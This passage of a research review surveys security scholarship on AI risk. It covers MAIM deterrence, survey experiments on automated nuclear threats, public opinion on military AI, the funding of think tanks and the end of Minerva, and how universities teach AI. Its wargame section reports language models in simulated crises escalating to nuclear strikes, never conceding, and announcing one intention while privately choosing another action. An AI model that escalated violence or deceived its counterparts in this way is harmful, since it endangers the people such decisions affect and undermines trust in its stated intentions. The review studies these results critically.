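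A rival could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing the data centres. If every major power expects this response, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists did when they analysed mutual destruction. This is only partly convincing, because they also suggest ways to build a stable regime out of that dynamic, so their paper is a policy proposal as well as a description.

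*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build advanced AI and accepts that mutual deterrence could prevent one. But such deterrence threatens military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles, and the paper judges that situation dangerously unstable.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument strengthens this objection. MAIM works best while sabotage is easy. If heavy investment eventually favours the defender in cyberspace, the cheap and deniable options will disappear just as AI projects become most advanced, and governments will have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

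The nuclear comparison is also loose. Under Mutual Assured Destruction, each side could retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch was hard to mistake for anything else. A state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, based on intelligence about what is happening inside a data centre. It might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It is also not obvious when an ordinary AI project becomes one that a rival should stop.

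### A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats

Theories like these are hard to test because there has been no nuclear war between states to study. Researchers can instead run survey experiments, in which they give people slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz used this method in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) to study threats from automated nuclear systems.

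A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can solve this old problem in deterrence by giving up some control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Letting a computer launch weapons automatically does this almost literally, because fear of retaliation can't stop a computer. The Soviet Union built a partial version, known as Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

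The experiment's story takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, the decision to launch stays with people. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO struck, and said whether they would support British participation in the strikes. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment three times in Britain:

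| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | 117 Members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO strikes | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for striking | Yes | Same direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
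| Nuclear accident seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |

The second survey was a harder test, because it left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Each MP read both versions, in random order, so that the small sample would yield as much information as possible.

The results from MPs fit the theory badly. In theory, automation works by making the threat more believable, but MPs became less willing to strike without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

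Despite the threat, between 42% and 47% of the first public sample still supported crossing Putin's red line. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on, and in a real crisis much would depend on whether anyone believed that. The experiment can show that automation changes how people judge a hypothetical threat, but not what a cabinet would do with missiles ready to launch, or whether any leader would accept the loss of control. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise states not to build such systems.

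### What the public thinks of military AI

Surveys can also measure opinion without trying to change it. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the human role became progressively smaller. The uses ranged from AI analysing satellite images to find supply routes to a defence system destroying enemy units with no human involved.

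People objected less than the debate over "killer robots" would suggest. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country, but average support for it fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale measuring this belief went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines that kill made almost no difference to the overall support score, although it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. A surprisingly small share of the variation in support, about 5%, was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

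Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the security dilemma may explain this. People who think AI is powerful and expect rivals to adopt it may want their own side to have it too, out of fear. Or perhaps some people think AI matters, for good and ill, and therefore score high on every measure. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

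The survey also can't show whether public opinion affects policy. It leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where military AI is a more immediate issue, and the fieldwork came before the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put the subject in the news. The autonomous weapon in the survey was defensive, and an offensive one might have received less support.

### Wargames between language models

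The newest method puts language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. The simplest version is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers can ask any model. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had experts write 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then swapped the names of countries to turn these into 66,473 questions.

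Jensen and colleagues tested seven models and found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven had some bias by country, and they often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues stress that the benchmark has no answer key, since foreign policy rarely has one correct choice. It can therefore show that models differ, but not which of them gives good advice. All seven models are now out of date.

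Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built something much closer to a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident, known only to the side that had it, replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

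In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Nuclear threats seldom worked; opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, mostly by escalating late.

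All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Payne interprets this as a sign that training left GPT-5.2 reluctant to choose all-out war even under pressure. Two cases are weak evidence for that, but they count against the claim that these models start nuclear wars whenever they can.

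The design probably encouraged some of the aggression. Prompts for one side included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the leaders was given an unpredictable character. Payne also concedes that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No humans played the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, but that study used a different game and older models.

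There are several explanations for why models escalate. Payne thinks the way developers train a model with human feedback explains some of the differences. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, and relatively few people have written about how to accept defeat. They also argue that games between models provide data about models but reveal little about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis.

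League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, attribute AI escalation to the design of the game. In their simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the conflict escalated to nuclear strikes. They don't claim that this result is conclusive, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the type of move. That experiment would be inexpensive, and it should come before any more headlines about aggressive AI.

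*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects how often models launch a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at no risk. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country it advised was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and 0% in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in Japanese lowered the launch rate even when the rest of the prompt stayed in English.

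Since the game and the goal were the same in both languages, League and Dawson's explanation can't be complete. The training texts seem to matter as well. Yet five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language, in a game where launching was always the winning move and the prompt never mentioned civilians. In Touchent, adding an instruction to think in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. If one sentence can change the rate that much, a single launch rate is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real ministry.

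Running more games won't fix this by itself. A thousand games with one model measure that model's behaviour in that game very precisely, including its quirks. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else happened in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical record. Comparing the models' behaviour with that of humans would help. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, begins to do this by matching the models' actions to a database of real international crises between 1945 and 2015. But no database can include cases from the top of the escalation ladder, because no nuclear power has ever escalated that far.

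### Do journals neglect loss of control and CBRN misuse?

Up to about 2024, the reviews mostly show academic journals favouring autonomous weapons and great-power rivalry over loss of control and CBRN misuse. Neither loss of control nor CBRN misuse is among Bode's four themes or Baele and Bukhari's three strands, although an article on either could count as governance. Baele and Bukhari mention a drug-discovery company whose AI found thousands of previously unknown nerve agents, but only as an example in their introduction. Jungherr and colleagues say that most academic debate about military AI has been about lethal autonomous weapons.

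Some of the neglect was deliberate. In the articles that Bahcecik reviewed, security scholars were sceptical of "alarmist" talk about machines taking over and often kept to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. Bahcecik worked from a pre-selected set of articles, so they may not be typical. Keeping to narrow AI was reasonable when armies had only narrow systems, but it is harder to defend now that general-purpose models are in military use. The lack of past cases is also a weak reason for the neglect, since the founders of nuclear strategy had almost none to study.

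In security research on AI, the same term can cover different subjects. When security scholars write about losing human control, they often mean that a battle moves too fast for its commanders, not that an AI system has escaped all human control. Nuclear weapons appear throughout this literature, but Schwartz and Horowitz, like Payne, write about states' own arsenals, not about a terrorist who uses AI to build a bomb. The claim of neglect is strongest for chemical and biological misuse and for AI systems escaping all human control.

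Work from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, published in *International Organization*, one of the field's leading journals, follows the older focus on states and their weapons, as do the survey and the wargames. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, gave loss of control as one of their reasons for deterrence, though they published online rather than in a security journal. Securitization research that builds on Nathan Sears's work has also taken up existential risk from AI.

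Security research does cover misuse in general. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism*, which the extremism research network VOX-Pol posted in May 2026, is a systematic review of research on how terrorists might use AI. Terrorism scholars and biosecurity specialists have their own journals, so a search limited to international relations would miss much of their work.

The claim is probably right about the main international relations journals up to 2024, but unproven for the two years since. Testing it would not be difficult. Two people could independently sort every article on AI in perhaps ten journals, including a few on terrorism and health security, by the danger each article discusses.

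## Which institutions and scholars work on it, and who pays?

University researchers mostly study how states and armed forces use AI. American think tanks publish more on misuse and loss of control, which journals have tended to neglect. This is partly because a few donors who worry about advanced AI fund a good deal of the think tanks' work on these dangers, while the US government has withdrawn much of its support for social science.

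### University centres

Many of the recent experiments and wargames come from a few centres. Michael Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz studied automated nuclear threats together. Horowitz is at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. He worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, including on its revised policy on autonomous weapons. Schwartz is at Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Strategy and Technology, which puts political scientists in a university best known for computer science and robotics.

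Andrew Reddie founded and directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. He and Ankit Panda wrote the 2026 article on why language models escalate, and Reddie was senior adviser on the FAS report *Converging Risks*. Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear wargames between language models, teaches at King's College London.

Ingvild Bode, at the Center for War Studies in southern Denmark, studies how armed forces create norms for autonomous weapons by using them, often before diplomats have agreed on anything. Michael Raska, at RSIS in Singapore, compares how countries' armed forces adopt AI, and co-edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023). RSIS also has Caballero-Anthony's centre on non-traditional security, so it covers both halves of the field, though mostly in separate programmes.

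### Think tanks and international bodies

Think tanks write for officials and legislators and usually publish faster than journals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University works on many areas of AI policy. In May 2026, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn published *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, about ways to express uncertainty over an AI catastrophe without assigning a probability.

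The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Paul Scharre has long written about autonomous weapons, is closer to the armed forces' concerns. In a March 2026 report on frontier models, CNAS (2026) approved of the urgency in the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force. In another report, from May, CNAS (2026) criticized people who work on AI and national security for paying little attention to how AI companies make money. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* also covers safety, including how likely a "race to the bottom" is.

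RAND has gone further into catastrophic risk. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate. They thought this would be extremely hard but could not rule it out.

FAS and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) cover the widest range of risks. Yong-Bee Lim led the FAS project, which covers biology, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and military AI. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners on much the same subjects, and on loss of control.

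Other groups are more specialised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concentrates on nuclear and biological dangers and, according to its *AI & Tech*, is setting up an early-warning system for risky new technologies. In Canada, Duncan Cass-Beggs runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation. He co-wrote *AI National Security Scenarios* with Matthew da Mota.

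The two best-known international bodies have a narrower focus because they mainly serve diplomats who negotiate over weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) both work largely on military AI. In 2025, SIPRI published a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer on how military AI could contribute to nuclear escalation.

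| Institution | Scholar | Main AI risks in recent work |
|---|---|---|
| Perry World House | Michael Horowitz | Military use, including nuclear weapons |
| Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology | Joshua Schwartz | Military use, including nuclear weapons |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Andrew Reddie | Escalation, and global risks more widely |
| King's College London | Kenneth Payne | Escalation between nuclear powers |
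| Center for War Studies | Ingvild Bode | Autonomous weapons |
| RSIS | Michael Raska | Military use |
| CSET | Andrew Lohn | Military use, misuse, catastrophic risk |
| CNAS | Paul Scharre | Military use, great-power competition |
| RAND | Michael Vermeer | Military use, misuse, loss of control |
| FAS | Yong-Bee Lim | Military use, misuse, loss of control |
| IST | Mariami Tkeshelashvili | Military use, misuse, loss of control |
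| UNIDIR | Yasmin Afina | Military use |
| SIPRI | Vladislav Chernavskikh | Military use, nuclear escalation |

Twelve of these thirteen institutions are in North America or Europe, and the other is in Singapore. Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have few groups of similar prominence. Part of this gap is only apparent, because English-language readers see little of what Chinese institutes publish. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, for example, has long held a dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

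UNIDIR partly fills this gap. Yasmin Afina's 2024 report *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* draws on consultations with governments in several regions, including meetings in Kenya and Chile. But consulting officials for a few days does not replace paying local researchers to choose their own questions, which may differ between a country worried about cheap drones in a civil war and one worried about nuclear parity.

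### The philanthropists

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for both the FAS report and the IST survey, as both organisations disclose. FAS also held its workshops jointly with FLI, and IST launched its project in October 2025 "with support from and in partnership with" the institute. Both organisations thank the same FLI employee, Hamza Chaudhry, in their reports. Most of FLI's wealth comes from one person, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021.

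The other major donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants and organisations, puts their giving to AI safety at about $336 million.

RAND has been one of the largest beneficiaries among security institutions. Open Philanthropy has recorded four gifts to it since 2023, worth $24.5 million in total:

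- Open Philanthropy first gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund.
- Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023, which also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.
- Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* adds $2.5 million for training and research.
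- Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* adds $6 million for the centre that does much of RAND's work on AI.

In each case, the donor let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. This keeps the donor out of individual studies, but it also means the donor was relying on Matheny's judgment. He had earlier founded CSET, which started in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

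Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of FLI, gave the same RAND centre $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. He and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, so two funders of research on AI risks have had a financial interest in an AI company.

RAND as a whole depends much less on donors. Its *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Federal agencies supplied about 71%, including $184.9 million from the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundation grants made up about 19%, and companies supplied less than 1%. These figures cover all of RAND's research, including health and education, so they don't show how far its AI centre depends on donors.

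Longterm Wiki also lists smaller grants of $365,361 to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation for work on AI and strategic stability, and $101,187 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) for work on risks from militarized AI. CNAS also takes money from arms manufacturers and technology companies, which have a stake in how the Pentagon buys AI.

More of the funding in Europe is public. The European Research Council financed Bode's main project on autonomous weapons, the Swedish government gives SIPRI an annual grant, and UNIDIR gets most of its money from voluntary government contributions.

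### The end of Minerva

The most important public programme of this kind for American university researchers was the Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, started it in 2008 because he thought the armed forces had made too many mistakes by failing to understand other countries. Minerva paid university social scientists to study questions of long-term strategic importance and published the results.

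In *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again*, Evans (2025), a philosopher who studies the ethics of new technology, explains why such a programme was necessary. The Mansfield Amendments of 1969 and 1973 had restricted the Pentagon to basic research with a clear link to a military function. Much of its other research moved to the National Science Foundation, which did not get enough extra money to continue it.

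Minerva was cheap by military standards. Social Science Space's *Latest Defense Department Minerva Grants Look at AI, Misinformation, Climate* (2023) puts its funding in the range of $20 million. In 2020 the first Trump administration proposed to end the programme, according to *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program* by COSSA, the lobby group for American social science. The programme survived, and a National Academies review that year praised the quality of its research.

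The Department of Defense's Minerva program ended in 2025. Full applications under its last call for proposals were due on 28 February. That same day, an Air Force official announced by email that the Pentagon would terminate a Minerva grant held by Eli Berman, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, whose team was building a mathematical model of combat between Israel and its enemies in Gaza. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later examined the reasons in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025). The termination letters said only that the work no longer served the department's priorities, and an internal spreadsheet cited an executive order on foreign aid.

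A week later, the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its whole social science portfolio. Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs* quotes a report in *Science* that the decision stopped 91 studies, saving about $30 million in the first year. Many of the cancelled studies had nothing to do with AI. One Department of Defense list includes $3.1 million to the University of Michigan for research on population change, climate and stability in Africa.

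But the political scientist Jason Lyall told *Science* that many others were about how AI and similar technologies are changing the battlefield. He worried that without such research, companies could more easily sell the Pentagon unproven products. Evans lost an Army-funded project on how predictions about AI's future influence defence policy. That topic is close to the central question of securitization research, and few other funders were likely to pay for the work.

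The courts have given some of the researchers partial relief. In September 2025, the district court ordered the Pentagon to restore grants, but only those of University of California researchers. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit narrowed an earlier order in the same case. Its ruling, *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), concerns grants from three civilian agencies, but the reasoning matters for Minerva too. The judges held that complaints about unexplained form letters, like those Berman received, probably belong in a different court, but that cancelling grants because of the views they express probably violates the First Amendment.

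The second point may help the researchers more. *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, by their lawyers at Farella Braun + Martel, says the Pentagon and four other agencies have since admitted that they chose grants for termination because the grants expressed, or seemed to express, views the administration disliked.

The Pentagon still gives universities a great deal of money, mainly for the physical sciences and engineering. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) describes five-year grants worth about $30 million a year in total, roughly what the Pentagon said it would save by ending 91 social science studies. The programme's past successes include fuel cells and X-ray imaging. Some social science funding continues. Dartmouth (2026) announced an award in September from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for work on geoeconomics.

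Civilian agencies may not fill the gap. COSSA's *The President's FY 2027 Budget Request for Social and Behavioral Science* (2026) reports a proposed 54.7% cut to the National Science Foundation, and according to George Mason University, the foundation would also lose its social science directorate. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026 and may do so again, but the uncertainty probably discourages people from starting long projects. Diaz, MacDonald and Allendoerfer's *2025 Survey of APSA Member Insights on the Current Policy Environment*, which surveyed 1,111 political scientists in spring 2025, found that 83.5% of those who depended on federal money feared losing it.

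### Do donors shape the agenda?

Some people worry that a few wealthy donors with similar views decide which dangers Washington hears about. This became a public controversy in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had made its first two gifts to RAND that year. The timing shows that a donor supported an institution with access to the White House, but not that the donor chose the policy.

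The institutions say they control their own conclusions. Under IST's Intellectual Independence Policy, supporters do not determine its authors' findings. FAS states that its report does not necessarily reflect its funders' positions, and RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it.

I expect most of these statements are true, but they address only the less important half of the objection. A donor can draw more attention to loss of control by funding a project on it, without interfering in the researchers' work. IST, for example, set out to learn how practitioners think about timelines and the probability of losing control, which are among FLI's main concerns. With a different funder, it might have asked more about faulty targeting software or wasteful procurement.

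There is some evidence that funded researchers depart from their donors' views. FAS fairly described the "mirage" camp, which thinks the dangers FLI warns about are mostly hype. But it then relied mainly on the other two views, as its funder would have preferred.

The better defence of the present donors is that hardly anyone else funds this work. Governments and arms companies fund research on military AI, but research on loss of control has no comparable backers, and the MacArthur Foundation, once a leading funder of nuclear policy, has left that field. Coefficient Giving itself has called for a wider range of donors, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. If the present donors withdrew, research on these risks would probably shrink without becoming more balanced.

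Government money is not neutral either. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cancelled a $9 million grant for "equitable AI", he said, as the AAU reports, "I need lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models". Some scholars had distrusted Pentagon funding long before. Inside Higher Ed reported that Zachariah Mampilly, a professor at the City University of New York, wrote on Twitter that it compromised political scientists' objectivity. In the same article, Jacob Shapiro of Princeton, who had worked on three grants from the Pentagon's Minerva programme, replied in effect that the programme had moved research in slightly different directions but had mostly added to it.

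Shapiro's answer probably applies to the philanthropists as well. Their money has increased research on neglected dangers and shifted the field towards the dangers they fear most. It is hard to judge how large that shift is without knowing how much of each group's AI work they pay for. RAND already breaks down its total revenue by source, and could do the same for its AI centre.

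## What are students, officers and diplomats taught about AI risks?

Security students can often choose a course on AI and war, but few have to take one. Courses on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, seem to be rarer. Some teaching about these risks happens outside degree programmes, in fellowships and student groups.

### Three kinds of teaching about AI

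A university that advertises AI in its security curriculum may mean any of these:

- AI as a tool: students learn to use chatbots to summarise documents, make forecasts or criticise an argument.
- AI in war and rivalry: students learn how armed forces use AI and how governments compete over it.
- AI as a source of catastrophic risk: students learn how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and how AI systems might escape human control.

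A programme can cover one of these without the others. A student who has "studied AI" may be very good at writing prompts, the instructions people give a chatbot, but not know how developers test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Teachers of politics and international relations have mostly discussed AI as a tool. In Duck of Minerva's *What Politics and IR can teach AI pedagogy* (2026), six lecturers at British universities complain that colleagues talk much more about how AI affects teaching than about what their discipline could teach about AI. They suggest asking who decides a model's ethical principles, or using just war theory to decide who is responsible when a machine kills. Their examples of high-stakes AI include autonomous weapons, predictive policing, border control and mass surveillance, but not engineered pathogens or loss of control.

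### Eight universities compared

Eight universities that publish course lists or syllabi in English give a rough picture of what students are taught. Five are American (Georgetown, MIT, Stanford, Georgia Tech and Columbia), and the others are King's College London, RSIS in Singapore and Reichman University in Israel. This is a convenience sample, with no university in continental Europe, India, Africa, Latin America or China, where national security studies is now a top-rank discipline.

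The documents, mostly from 2024 to 2026, range from full syllabi to lists of titles. A lecturer can add a week on AI without changing the catalogue, so a course description that omits AI is weak evidence that students never hear about it.

Master's students in security studies at Georgetown University can specialise in AI or avoid it. According to Georgetown University's *Curriculum*, they must all take two foundational courses, one on theories of security and one on strategy and military operations. The descriptions of both courses in Georgetown University's *Security Studies (SEST)* do not mention AI, although those of two undergraduate survey courses list it alongside nuclear weapons and terrorism. Master's students must also take a technology course, but one on energy or health would count. In 2024 Georgetown also offered an elective on AI and national security, which starts with how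 the technology works.

Georgetown University's *Concentrations* lists "catastrophic threats from cyber- and biosecurity" among the topics for international security, so AI would fit easily into what the programme already teaches. The catalogue may not reflect current teaching, since one description has a posting date from October 2008.

MIT's course 17.449, on emerging technologies, devoted two of its 26 sessions to AI in autumn 2024. The AI readings listed on MIT OpenCourseWare were mainly about military matters, including Chinese military innovation and the institutions behind automated warfare. Drones and autonomous weapons had their own session, as did biotechnology, for which students read an article on new bioweapons that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote. Because the course covered AI and biology separately, students may not consider what happens when someone combines them.

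*International Security* (Jordan and Rubin, 2026), a Georgia Tech syllabus for summer 2026, has 15 modules. One covers emerging technologies, including hypersonic missiles and quantum sensors. Only one of that module's seven readings has AI in its title. It is a primer for policymakers that Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz published in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. The last module is "Non-Traditional Security: The Environment", so these students learn the wider definition of security without applying it to AI. *Science, Tech, and Security* (Lindsay, 2024) describes a Georgia Tech elective that covers the battlefield effects of AI and ends with ethics.

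Two master's degrees at King's College London differ widely in how much they appear to cover AI. The War Studies MA has one required taught module, on the theory and practice of war, and none of the typical options in the university's *Teaching & modules* has AI in its title. A new online master's degree, which the university plans to run for students who start in 2026/27 and 2027/28, is entirely about AI and security. The university's *Applied Artificial Intelligence for Security MSc Modules* shows that students must learn some programming and machine learning, then take modules on responsible AI, strategy and AI, and international security and new technologies.

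The Ethics of AI looks like the King's option closest to catastrophic risk. Its description lists "long-term existential questions", but this may not mean human extinction, because the description also covers what it means to lead a meaningful life. Another option covers AI governance, including safety and human oversight, though a student can take only one of the two.

Columbia requires a course on the foundations of security policy and offers a separate seminar on AI (Columbia University, *International Security and Diplomacy*). Students in the seminar examine tools that forecast political, economic and military trends, and debate the ethics of using them (Columbia University, *AI & Conflict Prevention*, 2025). All 25 places were full in fall 2025 (Columbia University, *Fall 2025 International Security & Diplomacy IA6000*, 2025).

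RSIS offers a course on information and cyber warfare, but it is unclear from the title how much of the course is about AI. Reichman University's *Data, AI and Technology Cluster* covers the use of technology in violent conflict as well as ethical, regulatory and strategic debates about AI.

| Programme | Place of AI | Kind of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, Security Studies MA | Optional | War and rivalry |
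| MIT, course 17.449 | Two of 26 sessions | War and rivalry |
| Stanford, great power competition class | Compulsory within the class | Tool, with some war and rivalry |
| Georgia Tech, International Security | Part of one module | War and rivalry |
| Columbia, International Security and Diplomacy | Optional | Tool, and its ethics |
| King's, War Studies MA | Not in the listed titles | None visible |
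| King's, Applied AI for Security MSc | Compulsory | Tool, war and rivalry; perhaps catastrophic risk as an option |
| RSIS, Strategic Studies MSc | Unclear | Cyber warfare, perhaps with AI |
| Reichman, AI cluster | Main subject | War and rivalry, regulation |

None of these programmes appears to require students to study CBRN misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Georgetown or MIT could easily narrow this gap by adding a single session to an existing course.

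A survey of teachers would be better evidence than catalogues. The *Faculty Surveys* by the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project come closest. TRIP has surveyed international relations scholars seven times since 2004 about their teaching, research and views on foreign policy. In 2014, 5,139 (about 41%) of the 12,602 scholars it identified in 32 countries replied.

TRIP's description of these surveys doesn't mention AI. The latest survey it lists is from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the results can't show how teaching has changed since. TRIP also surveys only scholars with ties to political science departments or public policy schools, which would exclude most engineers and probably many people who teach intelligence analysts. Still, if TRIP added a question about which of the three kinds of AI teaching a lecturer offers, the answers would show more about what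 is taught than any comparison of course catalogues.

### Stanford, Coastal Carolina and Hilbert

Jordan and Rubin prohibit their students from submitting work written by AI. Steve Blank, Joe Felter and Eric Volmar of Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation required students in their class "Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition" to use AI, and graded their use of it.

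Stanford's *AI takes central role in national security classes* describes how students worked in teams of three or four, each studying one area of competition, such as semiconductors, space or AI itself. Each team had to interview people who worked in its area and write a policy memo. After some coaching on prompts, the teams used chatbots to summarise large amounts of text. Some then mapped the people and organisations involved in their topic and looked for connections. Others simulated interviews with experts to prepare for the real ones.

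One student, Nuri Capanoglu, said the class had gone from "a team of four to a team of fifty". Another, Jackson Painter, came to value the real interviews more, because people knew details that the AI missed. Both remarks come from a university news story, and nobody compared the students' memos with those of students who worked without AI.

Volmar defended the requirement by saying that today's models are the worst they will ever be, so students should practise with them now. The same forecast is a reason to teach students about the risks, since more capable models can do more harm, but that was apparently not the purpose of this class. Stanford students can study AI governance in a separate course by Persily, Reich and colleagues, listed under law, computer science, communication and political science.

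Coastal Carolina University, a public university in South Carolina, requires a course on emerging technologies for its new degree in cyber threat intelligence. In *Balancing the Liberal Arts and Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2025) explains how he runs it. Students first learn that language models reproduce patterns from their training texts and can therefore state false things fluently ("hallucinate"). They then practise "zero-shot" prompting, where the user describes the task without giving an example of a good answer, and "few-shot" prompting, where the user includes some examples, which usually improves the result.

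In one of Smith's exercises, students ask ChatGPT several times for a definition of critical thinking and get slightly different answers. They then ask for a definition by named scholars, and still have to check that it isn't made up.

The main paper is about an earlier technological breakthrough, such as the airplane:

1. Students write a case study of what drove its development.
2. Smith grades it.
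3. They give the paper to a language model, with a prompt that the class has designed, and ask for criticism.
4. They bring the criticism to class and discuss whether it is any good.

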